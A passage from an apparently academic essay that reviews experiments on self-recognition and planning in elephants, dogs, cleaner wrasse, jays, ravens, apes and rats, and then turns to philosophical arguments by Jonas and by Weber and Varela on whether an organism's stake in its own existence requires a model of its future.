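Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, gave 12 Asian elephants a version of this task. Each elephant had to step onto a rubber mat, pick up a stick and pass it to a person in front. In the test, a rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant couldn't deliver the stick without getting off. The elephants got off in an average of 42.3 of 48 trials, compared with only 3.3 of 48 when the stick was loose. Six of them succeeded on their first trial and the group averaged 9.5 successes in the first 12, so they had little need to learn the solution during the experiment.

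The elephants might have got off because the mat tugged at their feet when they pulled. Another control tested this by having a person pull on the rope while the elephant passed a stick sideways, which it could do without moving. The elephants got off in 12.1 of 48 trials, far less often than in the test, though a person can't pull as hard as an elephant. Dale and Plotnik could not run the most useful control, in which something else holds down the stick, because they couldn't find an object heavy enough. The elephants may have known only that the stick was stuck, and moved to get a better pull on it.

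In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021) asked dogs to hand their owners a toy while standing on a mat. Sometimes the toy was attached to the mat, so the dog had to get off to free it. Other times it was attached to the ground, so getting off didn't help. On the first attempt, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, and 14 of 32 left when the toy was attached to the ground. Over all the trials, dogs also left sooner when the toy was attached to the mat, and were more likely to be holding it as they went. Those that left when it was attached to the ground had usually dropped it, as if they had given up.

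This makes it unlikely that the dogs were just reacting to a toy that wouldn't move. But the two situations also felt different, because the mat rose under a dog's paws when it pulled a toy attached to the mat and lay still when the toy was attached to the ground. Lenkei and colleagues point out that only 5 of 49 dogs left when an experimenter tugged the mat, so the mat's movement alone was not enough to make most dogs leave. They infer that dogs may represent their own actions and the consequences of those actions.

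A simpler possibility is that the dogs followed the rule "if the floor moves when I pull, step off it". This requires a dog to distinguish a tug it causes (reafference) from one somebody else causes, but not to represent itself as heavy. Family dogs have plenty of chances to learn such a rule by pulling at blankets they are standing on, so success on the first attempt doesn't rule it out. Researchers could test it with a mat that rose whenever the dog pulled, even though the dog could see that the toy was attached to something else. If the dogs stayed on that mat, their behavior would be much harder to explain without assuming that they understood the effect of their own weight.

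### The mirror test

An animal can pass the mat tests without seeing itself from outside. In the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter puts a mark on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches or scrapes the mark when it has a mirror and leaves the mark alone when it doesn't. Like the man who saw burning trousers in a shop window, it has to connect a figure it can see with its own body.

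Chimpanzees were the first animals to pass the mirror test, and most species tested have failed. The biologist Masanori Kohda and his colleagues in Osaka tried it on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. Many of these parasites look like brown dots, so a brown dot should interest a wrasse more than a spot of paint interests an elephant. A wrasse has no hands to touch the mark with, but it can try to scrape it off against a rock.

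The first of these studies, *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (Kohda, Hotta and colleagues, 2019), tested ten fish that had never seen a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections, but the fighting stopped within a week. Meanwhile, the fish began to do odd things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down. The researchers thought the fish might be checking whether the reflection moved when they did. The researchers then injected a dot of brown plastic under the skin of four fish's throats. Three of the four scraped their throats after swimming up to the mirror, and none did so without a mirror.

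The journal's editors added a note that expert reviewers had disagreed about the paper. In a commentary published with it, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal accepted that marked fish often turned so that they could have seen the mark in the mirror, but thought that calling this self-inspection was a generous interpretation. Gallup and James Anderson wanted more fish and stricter controls. One worry was that the fish scraped because they could feel the injected dot while seeing a spot in the mirror.

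Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, responded with a series of new tests:

| What the fish had or saw | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|
| Brown mark, with a mirror | 14 of 14 |
| Brown mark, without a mirror | 0 of 14 |
| Blue or green mark, with a mirror | 0 of 6 |
| Brown mark, on first seeing a mirror | 5 of 9 |
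| Brown mark, facing another marked fish | 0 of 6 |

If the feel of the plastic alone had made the fish scrape, they would have scraped the blue and green marks too, since those were made of the same plastic as the brown ones. When the researchers injected the plastic about three millimetres deep, where it irritated the fish, the fish scraped their throats at similar rates with and without a mirror. Moving the mirror to the other end of the tank did not make the fish aggressive again, although moving a mirror had made two rhesus macaques aggressive again in an older experiment.

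A fish might still pass the mirror test by matching the movements it sees with the movements it feels, without any lasting idea of what it looks like. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) tested this with photographs, which don't move, in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*. Before seeing a mirror, the fish attacked photographs of themselves about as often as photographs of strangers, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mirror test, they attacked strangers 20.2 times and themselves only 1.4 times. They also rarely attacked a photograph of their own face on a stranger's body (2.1 times), but often attacked one of a stranger's face on their own body (19.0 times).

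Ten fish that had spent days with their reflections may have learned only that the face in the mirror belonged to a harmless neighbour. Fish attacked a familiar neighbour's photograph more than their own when it appeared out of place. But the two were familiar in different ways, because the neighbour had been a real fish that could invade their territory, and the fish in the mirror never had.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by familiarity. They showed each of eight unmarked fish a photograph of itself with a brown mark added to the throat, and six of the fish scraped their own throats. None did so after seeing a photograph of a familiar fish with the mark, or a photograph of itself without it. This also answers the worry that the fish were feeling the mark, since these fish had no plastic in their throats. But the evidence is thin, because one fish did 14 of the 22 scrapes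 and three of the others scraped only once.

### Does a wrasse know how big it is?

Cleaner wrasse tend to lose fights with larger rivals, so knowing their own size would help them. In *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (2024), Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues tested 15 fish with photographs of strangers that were 10 per cent larger than themselves, the same size, or 10 per cent smaller. At first, the fish were equally aggressive to all three. Eight then spent a week with a mirror and the other seven did not. When the researchers showed them new photographs, the fish without mirrors were as aggressive as before. Those with mirrors were much less aggressive to the larger and same-sized strangers than to the smaller ones.

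A partition prevented the fish from seeing the photograph and the mirror at once, so Kobayashi and colleagues think the fish compared the stranger with a mental image of their own body. But the fish could still swim round to the mirror, and did so most often when the stranger was larger. They may also have remembered the size of the fish in the mirror without taking it to be themselves. A wrasse that had spent a week facing an opponent that matched its every move might sensibly avoid any fish at least that big. The remembered image would then be of the wrasse's own body, but the wrasse would not know that. The throat-scraping is better evidence of self-recognition, because the fish acted on its own body in response to what it saw.

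In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one, after they had stopped attacking the reflection and apparently checked how it moved. Sogawa and colleagues argue that the fish couldn't have acquired self-awareness so fast and must have had it already.

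That argument needs caution. In 2022, the same group had expected fish without experience of mirrors to do badly, as Gallup and Anderson's criteria required, and acknowledged that sceptics would see the five that scraped as a problem. Three years later, it treated a very similar result as evidence of rapid self-recognition. Either reading is possible, but two hours may also be long enough for a clever fish to learn how a reflection moves. Beforehand, the fish may have had only the ability to compare felt and seen movements, which is much less than awareness of a self.

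Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) report in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that 37 of 38 wrasse had passed the standard mirror test by late 2025. They conclude that the early ancestors of all living vertebrates were probably self-aware. The pass rate is impressive, but the Osaka group ran all of these experiments, and Gallup and Anderson had asked for results from different laboratories. It is reasonable to believe that wrasse can use a reflection to learn about their own bodies, but there is less support so far for conclusions about how the vertebrate mind evolved.

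### Barron and Klein on insects

Even if a bee needs only a simple rule to fly through a gap, it may have a richer model of itself for other purposes. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016) that insects have such a model and that it gives them a subjective point of view.

Barron and Klein start from a theory by the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who holds that structures in the midbrain, below the cortex, are enough for basic experience in humans. Part of his evidence is that some children born with almost no cortex smile, laugh and show preferences. According to Barron and Klein, the midbrain combines information about the surroundings, the animal's movements and its needs, and so models a moving body in space. They argue that the insect brain does the same with different structures, and conclude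 that insects have experiences too. They contrast insects with nematode worms, which move around more when hungry but search at random. A hungry bee flies back to where it has found food before.

If they are right, claim 1 is doubtful. A bee would be a subject because it has a model of its body in its surroundings, whether or not it can predict how it will fare.

But a brain can use a spatial model without its owner experiencing what is in it. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who had lost the main visual area on both sides of his brain and had no conscious sight. He walked down a corridor and avoided every obstacle in it, without knowing that he had done anything unusual. Barron and Klein could reply that he was still a conscious subject who had lost one kind of experience, so his case does not show that a whole animal could get by with none. That reply is fair,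 but their argument is still incomplete. Even if Merker is right about the human midbrain, which many neuroscientists dispute, the midbrain might support experience because it models a body in space, or because of some other feature that insect brains lack. Nobody has found a way to separate these possibilities, so for now the bee's model is a reason to take seriously the possibility that bees have experiences, but it does not show that they do.

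### Why no single test is enough

Children begin to pass the mat test and the mirror test at about the same age, between 18 and 24 months, which suggests that the two depend on one ability. But dogs pass the mat test and fail the mirror test, perhaps because smell matters more to them than sight. Animals can also fail the mirror test for other reasons, even if they can recognise themselves. Gorillas usually avoid looking each other in the face, which may stop them from studying their reflections. A researcher who had used only blue marks would have concluded that cleaner wrasse can't recognise themselves.

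Laurenzi, Raffone and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals*, explain such mismatches with the Pattern Theory of Self, which Gallagher developed for humans. On this theory, a self is a pattern of nine kinds of feature: bodily processes, basic experience, emotion, relations with others, psychological and cognitive abilities such as self-recognition, reflection on one's own desires, a sense of one's life as a story, the use of tools and other belongings, and social norms. Each comes in degrees, and none is necessary or sufficient for having a self. An elephant might have most of them, while an ant might have something like emotion but no sense of its life as a story.

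The theory fits the dogs well, since they may know their bodies in detail and have no interest in how they look. It also explains why passing one test cannot prove that an animal has a self. But Laurenzi and colleagues don't say how much of the pattern is enough for a self. They count a hermit crab's use of a shell as an example of one feature, and it is unclear whether a creature with only that feature and a few simple bodily processes would be a self, or how to test this by experiment.

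The theory is incompatible with claim 1, because if no feature is necessary, a model of one's own future isn't either. But this gives a defender of claim 1 little reason to change their mind, because Laurenzi and colleagues assume that no feature is necessary, and the mismatches between tests support that assumption only for the abilities the tests measure.

All these abilities concern the body in the present. The bee has to fit through the gap in front of it, the dog is standing on the mat, and the wrasse sees what looks like a parasite on its throat. Gallup thought an animal that recognised itself in a mirror could also represent itself in the past and future. Kohda and colleagues reject that inference, even though they make larger claims for their fish than almost anyone else does.

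## Do animals foresee their own future?

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act to meet a need they don't have yet. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis named it in 1997 after Doris Bischof-Köhler and Norbert Bischof. If it is right, a hungry vole can search for food and may plan a route to it, but a vole that has just eaten can't store seeds in anticipation of tomorrow's hunger.

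Many animals store food when they are full, but they may not have the future in mind. Young squirrels bury nuts before their first winter, and scrub-jays with no food to hide will hide stones. This suggests an inherited urge to store things. Natural selection could have favoured the urge because it prevents starvation, whether or not the animal knows that.

Someone who packs her lunch straight after breakfast has to predict that she will be hungry, although she feels full. An animal that did the same would have a projected self-model, so planning for a future need is the closest thing researchers have to a behavioural test for one. But an animal might take food to a place because food is usually scarce there, without predicting its own hunger. The test would also miss a hungry vole that compared two routes to the same seeds by predicting how it would fare on each, because the vole would be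 acting on a need it already had.

### Jays and tomorrow's breakfast

In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge reported an experiment with eight California scrub-jays, members of the crow family that hide food and return for it later. On six mornings, each jay spent two hours shut in one of two rooms. It always found breakfast in one room and never in the other. The breakfast was powdered, so the jay couldn't hide it. On the sixth evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the jay whole pieces of food and let it into both rooms. According to the review *Time in mind*, the jays hid about 16.3 pieces on average in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and kibble in the other, and they tended to hide each food in the room where they hadn't been given it.

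Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, counts Raby's experiment with jays as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. He says the jays stored food every night, which would have let them learn by trial and error where a store was most useful. But Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, report that the jays stored food only once. They are probably right, because one of them helped run the original experiment, and if so, trial and error can't explain the result.

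The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another explanation: jays tend to store each kind of food where they haven't come across it before. This would spread out their supplies, so a thief that found one store would miss the others. A jay with this tendency needs to remember where it has seen food, but not to predict anything.

Shettleworth's explanation and foresight both fit Raby's results, because a room that had been empty every morning would presumably be empty the next day too. Amodio and colleagues tried to distinguish the two. Their Eurasian jays visited rooms A, B and C in rotation for nine days and found food every other day. A jay that found food on the first day therefore found it twice in A, once in B and twice in C. If Shettleworth's explanation was right, the jay would store food in B, where food had been scarcest. But the tenth day would put it in A without food, so a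 jay that looked ahead would store food in A, or in A and C if it looked three days ahead.

The jays did neither. Six completed this version of the experiment, and three divided their food almost equally among the rooms. Quito, for example, hid 9, 8 and 8 pieces. Another jay, Wellington, hid only two pieces altogether. When Amodio and colleagues compared the explanations statistically, an equal division had a probability of 0.72, Shettleworth's explanation 0.16 and foresight 0.002. An experiment with two kinds of food also favoured an equal division.

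This doesn't show that jays can't plan. Wild jays are unlikely to meet a food supply that comes and goes every other day, and the visits lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours. But researchers have also had difficulty confirming Raby's finding in other experiments. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, reports that Canada jays failed the breakfast test, although that experiment had only six birds.

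In 2007, Sérgio Correia and colleagues tested whether scrub-jays would store food they would want later over food they wanted at the time, which Raby's experiments had not tested. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it but will still eat another. The researchers gave jays plenty of one food, then let them store both that food and a different one. Before recovering their stores, some jays ate their fill of the first food again, while others ate their fill of the different one. The second group came to store a larger share of the first food, which they were tired of when storing but would want when they recovered it.

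According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the jays did not prefer to store the food they would want later. The share of one food can rise just because a bird stores less of the other. Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, tried to answer such criticisms by testing jays that could store food for two future occasions, when they would want different foods. They report that the jays stored the food they would want on each occasion, despite what they wanted when storing it.

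In both of these studies, the jays stored and recovered food over several rounds. A jay that found kibble just when it wanted kibble might have remembered putting it there and become more likely to do so again. That would require a good memory but not foresight. This kind of learning can't explain what Raby's jays did, but Amodio and colleagues point out that every one of these experiments can be explained by either it or Shettleworth's tendency. A defender of foresight can reply that foresight alone would explain them all.

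If jays do look ahead, they seem to pay little attention to how long they will have to wait for their food. Stored food can be stolen or rot, so jays have a reason to store it where they can get it back soon, but *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports no such preference.

### How learning could look like foresight

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) showed in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* that a single explanation without foresight is also possible. They simulated a jay with a separate inclination to store each kind of food in each place. When the jay is hungry for a food and could store it somewhere, its inclination to store that food there slowly grows. The inclination also grows when the jay looks for food it has hidden there and finds it fresh, and shrinks when the food is rotten or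 missing.

In the room without breakfast, the simulated jay is hungry all morning, so its inclination to store food there increases. In the other room it eats and its hunger fades, so its inclination to store food there hardly changes. When it gets food to hide on the sixth evening, it hides more in the room where it had been hungry. It doesn't have to remember being hungry there or predict that it will be hungry there again. This also works when the two rooms have different foods, because a jay that has eaten only kibble is still hungry for peanuts.

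The effect of finding or not finding food explains another 2007 experiment, by Selvino de Kort and colleagues. Eight jays hid worms in tray A while a cover kept them out of tray B. For four of the jays, the researchers secretly moved the worms to tray B before the birds returned. After two rounds, those four preferred to hide worms in B, while the others still preferred A. In the simulation, each time a jay searches tray A and finds nothing, it becomes less inclined to use that tray.

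Brea and colleagues also simulated a jay that does look ahead. It keeps a record of events, finds past occasions like the present one and replays what happened next. This jay explained the results of 28 experiments no better than the one without foresight. When the simulations included as many birds as the real experiments, the jay without foresight reproduced the key statistical results only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, it reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of them.

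The fit is less impressive than it looks from these figures, because Brea and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each experiment. No single group of settings reproduced the differences between experiments for either kind of jay. The simulations do show that a jay could behave as real jays have in these experiments without representing tomorrow, though real jays may produce the same behaviour in another way.

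### Apes and ravens that save tools

An ape or a raven that keeps a tool for later can't be relying on an inherited urge to hide food. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get food out of a device. They then blocked the device and left out two suitable tools and six useless ones. The apes had to leave the room, and when they came back an hour later, the device was unblocked but any tools they had left behind were gone. They took a suitable tool with them and brought it back more often than expected by chance. One bonobo and one orangutan also succeeded when the wait was 14 hours.

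In 2008, Mathias and Helena Osvath let two chimpanzees and an orangutan choose a hose that they could use as a straw to drink fruit soup 70 minutes later. The apes usually took the hose, even over a piece of fruit they could eat at once. When the researchers repeated the offer straight afterwards, the apes tended to take the fruit, as if they saw no use for a second hose. They also picked out unfamiliar objects that would work as straws.

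In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results with five ravens. The ravens had learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to give a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. In the test, they could pick one object from a tray containing the stone or cap and several useless things, and could use it 15 minutes later. They chose correctly and used the object in roughly four out of five trials, and did at least as well when the delay was 17 hours. They also often chose the stone or cap over a small piece of food they could eat immediately.

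Neither the apes nor the ravens had to act against a present desire. They would probably have eaten the reward if offered it when they picked the tool, so a present desire for it could explain their choice. These experiments therefore don't refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, even if the animals were looking ahead.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf also doubted that the ravens were looking ahead. They pointed out in 2017 that the stone and the cap, unlike the useless objects, had earned the ravens food during training. The ravens may have picked the stone just because it had become valuable to them, much as a person might pick up a coin from the pavement without planning to buy anything.

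### Lind's model of the ravens

The following year, Johan Lind simulated both the raven study and Mulcahy and Call's ape study, using an animal that only learns by association. The simulated animal stores two kinds of value. One is the value of doing something in a given situation, *v*. The other is the value of the situation itself, *w*, which it learns from what tends to follow. When the animal does *B* in situation *S* and finds itself in situation *S′*, the values change as follows:

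Δ*v*(*S*, *B*) = α[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = α[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)]

Here Δ means "the change in", *u* is the built-in value of something, such as food, and α is the speed of learning. Each value moves part of the way towards the value of whatever came next. Because *w*(*S′*) is included, a situation can become valuable by leading to another situation that leads to food.

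Suppose a raven sees a stone, picks it up, holds it over the box and drops it in, which releases food worth 10. Let α be 0.5, and let all the learned values start at 0. The first time the raven succeeds, the food raises the value of holding the stone over the box to 5. Seeing the stone still has no value, because holding it had none when the raven picked it up. The second time, seeing the stone leads to a situation already worth 5, so its value rises to 2.5. The values then continue to climb:

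| Successes | Value of holding the stone over the box | Value of seeing the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 6.88 |

In this example, the value of picking up the stone rises in step with the value of seeing it, reaching 6.88 after four successes. The raven chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β*v*), where *v* is the option's value and β determines how strongly the raven favours higher values. If β is 1 and a small piece of food is worth 2, the raven will choose the stone over the food about 99 per cent of the time. It will choose the stone over a useless object, worth 0, even more often.

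The 17-hour delay makes no difference to this choice. The raven learned to value the stone during training, so it doesn't need to think about the box when it sees the stone again. When the box returns the next day, seeing it with the stone triggers the next action the raven learned.

The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, but Lind concluded only that nobody can rule out that real ravens learn this way. The apes' second choice is harder to explain like this, because if the sight of a hose had become more attractive than fruit, they should have taken another hose. But there were only three apes, and they might have learned to value a hose differently when they already had one.

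A more informative test would show a raven either the box or the person who accepts caps, then offer it the stone and the bottle cap together. The raven would have gotten food with both objects before, so to pick the useful one consistently, it would have to be sensitive to which problem it was going to face. Even this might not require a projected self-model, since a raven could learn to associate the box with the stone.

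### Thirsty monkeys and hungry bats

In 2006, Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts published an experiment that comes closer to testing whether an animal can act for a need it doesn't currently have. Dates make squirrel monkeys thirsty. Two monkeys could choose between one date and four, with no water in the cage, and they normally preferred four. The researchers then began returning the water much sooner if a monkey chose one date. The monkeys switched to one, although they weren't thirsty when they chose. Rats in a similar experiment kept taking the larger amount, and rhesus macaques also appear to fail this test, according to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*

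The monkeys changed their preference over many trials, so they may have learned that taking four dates ends badly. A person can avoid a food that once made her ill without imagining being ill again. This kind of learning couldn't explain choosing a single date the first time the rule applied, but the monkeys couldn't have known the rule at that point.

Wild animals have more experience of the choices they face. In 2024, Lee Harten and colleagues reported on Egyptian fruit bats they had tracked around Tel Aviv. When the researchers kept bats in the colony for a day, the bats went back to the trees they had been using. When the researchers kept them in longer, the bats avoided trees that would have run out of fruit in the meantime. On ordinary evenings, bats often flew straight to a distant tree, passing others where they had eaten recently, and flew faster when the tree was farther away. Bats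 that left early tended to go to trees with sugary fruit, while those that left later looked for protein.

The bats probably knew where they were going when they set off. But they were already hungry, so even a bat with a detailed plan would be acting on a need it had at the time. Their flight speed is also hard to interpret, since a bat might fly faster on a long route because the route is familiar or free of obstacles. Their behavior after a long stay in the colony suggests that they kept track of how long they had been there, and they could have used this to infer what the trees were like *now*.

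### Do animals represent other times at all?

Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack argued in 2019 that animals may keep only a model of the present. Such an animal would update the model when something changes, without keeping a record of how things used to be. They contrast this with thinking about time, which requires representing an event as happening at a time other than now. An animal that only updates its model can still behave differently as time passes, because its internal state can change.

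Experiments on scrub-jays' memories show how much this could explain. In one, jays stored crickets and peanuts in a different tray on each of three days. On the fourth and fifth days, they got back the first two trays, each three days after they had filled it, and found that the crickets had rotted. On the sixth day, they searched the third tray less for crickets than for peanuts, although they had never found a rotten cricket in it.

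A jay could work out how old the crickets in the last tray were by remembering the day it filled the tray, but the simulated jay that Brea and colleagues designed doesn't represent that day. Each night, its memory of a store moves to the next layer of a network, so the layer shows how old the store is. After finding rotten crickets, it learns to avoid crickets whose memory is in the layer for three-day-old stores, so it can judge whether a tray is still good to eat from.

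Zentall thinks animals can do more than this. He describes an experiment in which rats smelled between 4 and 11 odours in a row and learned to pick the third from last. They didn't know when a list would end, so they couldn't single out the right odour as they smelled it. The rats then searched for food in a maze whose paths had odours for the first time. Researchers unexpectedly tested them on the third from last, and all of them chose correctly. This is good evidence that rats can go back through a series of events they had no reason to memorise. Hoerl and McCormack could reply that a rat may remember the order of the odours without representing when it smelled each one. Even if rats can recall past events, they might not be able to imagine future ones.

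The dispute affects claims 1 and 2, that a projected self-model is necessary for being a self and for normative concern, respectively. In *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) assume that crows and jays are conscious. They treat the experience of a self and the unity of experience over time as separate dimensions, so a bird could have much of one and little of the other. If jays are conscious subjects and Hoerl and McCormack are right about them, claim 1 is false. Evidence that jays can foresee their own future would answer this objection, but it wouldn't show that foresight is *necessary* for anything.

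Van Woerkum-Rooker (2024), in *Ecologies of Animal Minds*, is more sceptical than Hoerl and McCormack, because he tries to explain animals' memory and anticipation without appealing to mental representations. He criticises researchers for starting with a theory of human thinking, in which the brain fills in what the senses leave out, and then looking for the same thing in other species. He uses the word "anthropofabrication" for making animals seem like us by picking out the features that look human.

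Van Woerkum-Rooker starts instead from affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers an animal with a particular body. For a bee, a wide enough gap is an opportunity to fly through. Affordances can be nested within longer activities. For a jay, loose soil is an opportunity to hide a nut, as part of an activity that includes coming back for it. An experienced jay responds to such opportunities more skilfully, as a good footballer does to gaps in a defence, without needing to picture itself digging up the nut.

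This is a useful warning against assuming that jays store food the way people pack lunch. But on the sixth evening of Raby's experiment, neither room contained breakfast, so the jays must have treated the rooms differently because the earlier mornings had changed something in their brains. Van Woerkum-Rooker can say that the mornings changed how the jays respond to each room without giving them a representation of anything. The growing inclinations in Brea's simulation could be a change of that kind. Van Woerkum-Rooker's approach has more difficulty with evidence from rats, whose brain activity sometimes corresponds to a place where the rat isn't.

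### What a rat's brain does at a fork

The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. By recording enough of them at once, researchers can tell where a rat is. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish used this method on rats that had stopped at a fork in a maze, where rats often look one way and then the other, especially while they are still learning. During these pauses, the place cells for the path ahead fired in order, first along one branch and then along the other, as though the rat were running down each. Rats pause less once a route has become a habit, which suggests that they pause to compare the options.

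Chun-Ting Wu and colleagues found something similar in frightened rats in 2017. They gave the rats mild shocks at one end of a track and later put them back on it. The rats would walk towards the shock zone, then stop and turn back before reaching it. Just before they turned, their place cells often replayed the path from where they were standing to the shock zone.

In both experiments, the activity could have been a by-product of the rat's decision rather than part of making it. Chongxi Lai and colleagues showed in 2023 that rats can at least use such activity. They connected the hippocampus to a virtual-reality display through a computer that worked out which place the activity represented. In one task, the display moved the rat to whatever place its brain activity represented, and the rats learned to reach a goal this way. In another, the rat stayed where it was and moved an object to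 the goal by activating the cells for that place.

These findings are good evidence that a rat's brain can represent a place where the rat isn't, but much weaker evidence that the rat represents *itself* there. Activity that represents a place doesn't by itself show who or what is supposed to be there. Place cells usually track the animal's own position, so a sweep down the left branch could represent the rat itself on the left. But Lai's rats used the same kind of activity to move an object, and in 2018 Teruko Danjo and colleagues found cells in the rat hippocampus that fire according to where another rat is.

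When a rat is alone at a fork, it is the only animal that can go down either branch, so a sweep could concern the rat without representing it, just as the Z-landers' remarks about rain concern Z-land without mentioning it. Such a sweep would guide the rat's choice as well as one that represented the rat.

The activity also does not show that the rat represents a later time, since place cells replay paths that a rat has already taken and paths that it never takes. The order of firing shows the order of places along the path, but not whether the run belongs to the past, the future or neither. A rat that turns back before the shock zone may be predicting pain, or the thought of that end of the track may frighten it now. In Lind's model, too, an animal can assign a value to a situation without predicting what will happen in it.

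A projected self-model predicts how the system itself will fare, so evidence that a rat has one would have to show that its choices depend on its own expected condition. Suppose one branch of a maze led through a narrow pipe, and the rat could eat a large meal before reaching it. If the rat avoided the pipe only when it was about to eat the meal, and did so before it had ever got stuck, that would be hard to explain unless it had represented its future body. The sweeps recorded so far show where the rat might go, but not what state it would be in when it arrived.

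### Do rats have a model of themselves?

Słuszkiewicz (2025), in *Of Rats and Men III*, thinks that rats probably foresee their own future. He argues that to compare possible actions, an animal needs a model of the world coupled with a model of itself in that world. He connects this with Hohwy's idea of self-evidencing, which means gathering evidence for one's own existence. Even an oil drop does this in the broad sense, so Słuszkiewicz uses Hohwy's criteria to look for a more sophisticated form. A creature with this form should respond to perceptual illusions, explore when it is uncertain, monitor its own performance and control its impulses.

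Rats do well by these standards. Their pupils shrink when they see a pattern that looks brighter than it is. While learning to tell objects apart, they give up some rewards at first to spend more time gathering information. In 2014, Adam Steiner and Redish found what they interpreted as regret in rats that could wait for food at several stations or skip them. If a rat skipped a good offer and then met a bad one, it often looked back at the station it had left, while some of its brain cells fired much as they did when it entered that station.

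Most of this doesn't require a self-model. A rat fooled by a bright pattern has made a mistake about light, and a rat that looks back at a station it skipped may be representing only the station and entering it. The best evidence for a self-model is an experiment in which rats produced time intervals and then, without external feedback, showed by their choices how far off each one had been. These rats had some information about their own performance, which resembles the estimates of reliability in Deane's theory. That could count as a self-model, but it covers an action the rat has just completed, not how the rat will be later.

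Słuszkiewicz also mentions mice that noticed a spot on their own heads in a mirror if the spot was heavy enough to feel and they had lived with mice of the same strain. He reasons that rats might model themselves even better, but accepts that nobody has confirmed this. In another experiment, rats learned to drive small vehicles and were more stressed as passengers than as drivers. He takes this as a sign that rats have a sense of agency, but losing control of their movement may stress animals even if they don't represent themselves as being in control.

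Słuszkiewicz suggests a further test, based on a design by Antonella Tramacere and Colin Allen. People tend to perceive the interval between an action and its effect as shorter when the action is their own. Experimenters would first train rats to go to one place after a short interval and to another after a long one. One rat would then start each interval by pressing a lever while a second rat watched. If the rats that pressed the lever judged the same intervals to be shorter than the watchers did, they might be registering the action as their own. Słuszkiewicz would interpret this as a basic sense of ownership. That sense would require foresight of no more than a second or two, so the test could help show that a rat has a minimal self, but not that it has any idea of how it will be tomorrow.

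## Can there be concern without a model of the future?

According to claim 2, normative concern requires a projected self-model. A bacterium shows no sign of foresight, but it can starve. If starving is a failure by the bacterium's own standard, then the bacterium has normative concern and claim 2 is false. Experiments on jays and rats can't settle this, because they test whether an animal has foresight, not what it would lack without it. The main case against claim 2 comes from philosophers of biology who think an organism has something at stake just by being alive.

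### Jonas on metabolism

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made this case in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, without having to do anything, whereas a vole replaces its matter throughout its life and would die if it stopped. The vole's organisation depends on a supply of new atoms, but not on any particular ones. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom".

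Jonas thought an organism's existence was its own achievement, because it exists only by continually exchanging matter with its surroundings. It can fail to keep itself going at any moment, so staying in existence is a task for it, and food, warmth and poison are good or bad for it. A stone can be destroyed, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence, so nothing is good or bad for it. Jonas believed that even the simplest cell has this stake in its own existence, and he credited it with a faint inner life.

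Jonas did give the future a role. In his view, life faces forward in time as well as outward into space, because a creature in need lacks something now that it has to get next. But a creature can need things without representing the future at all. Jonas puts need before foresight, which reverses the order that defenders of claim 2 propose.

Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela combined Jonas's argument with a theory of the living cell in *Life after Kant* (2002). Immanuel Kant had observed that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, so that each seems to exist for the sake of the rest. He thought we can't help seeing purposes in organisms but can't know that they are there. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana had already defined a living thing as autopoietic, or self-producing, which means that it is a network of processes that makes the components, including a boundary,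 that keep the network running. They denied that such systems have purposes, but Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant* argues that a self-producing system really does have the purpose of maintaining itself, and that its surroundings have a significance they would otherwise lack.

Weber and Varela's example is a bacterium in sugary water. Sugar in itself is only a molecule, but they consider it food from the bacterium's standpoint because the bacterium's existence depends on it. Like the simplest creature that Corcoran and colleagues imagined, *E. coli* keeps swimming while the sugar concentration is rising and otherwise tumbles. It detects a rise by comparing the concentration over the last second or so with the concentration over the few seconds before. This comparison doesn't include the bacterium's state an hour from now.

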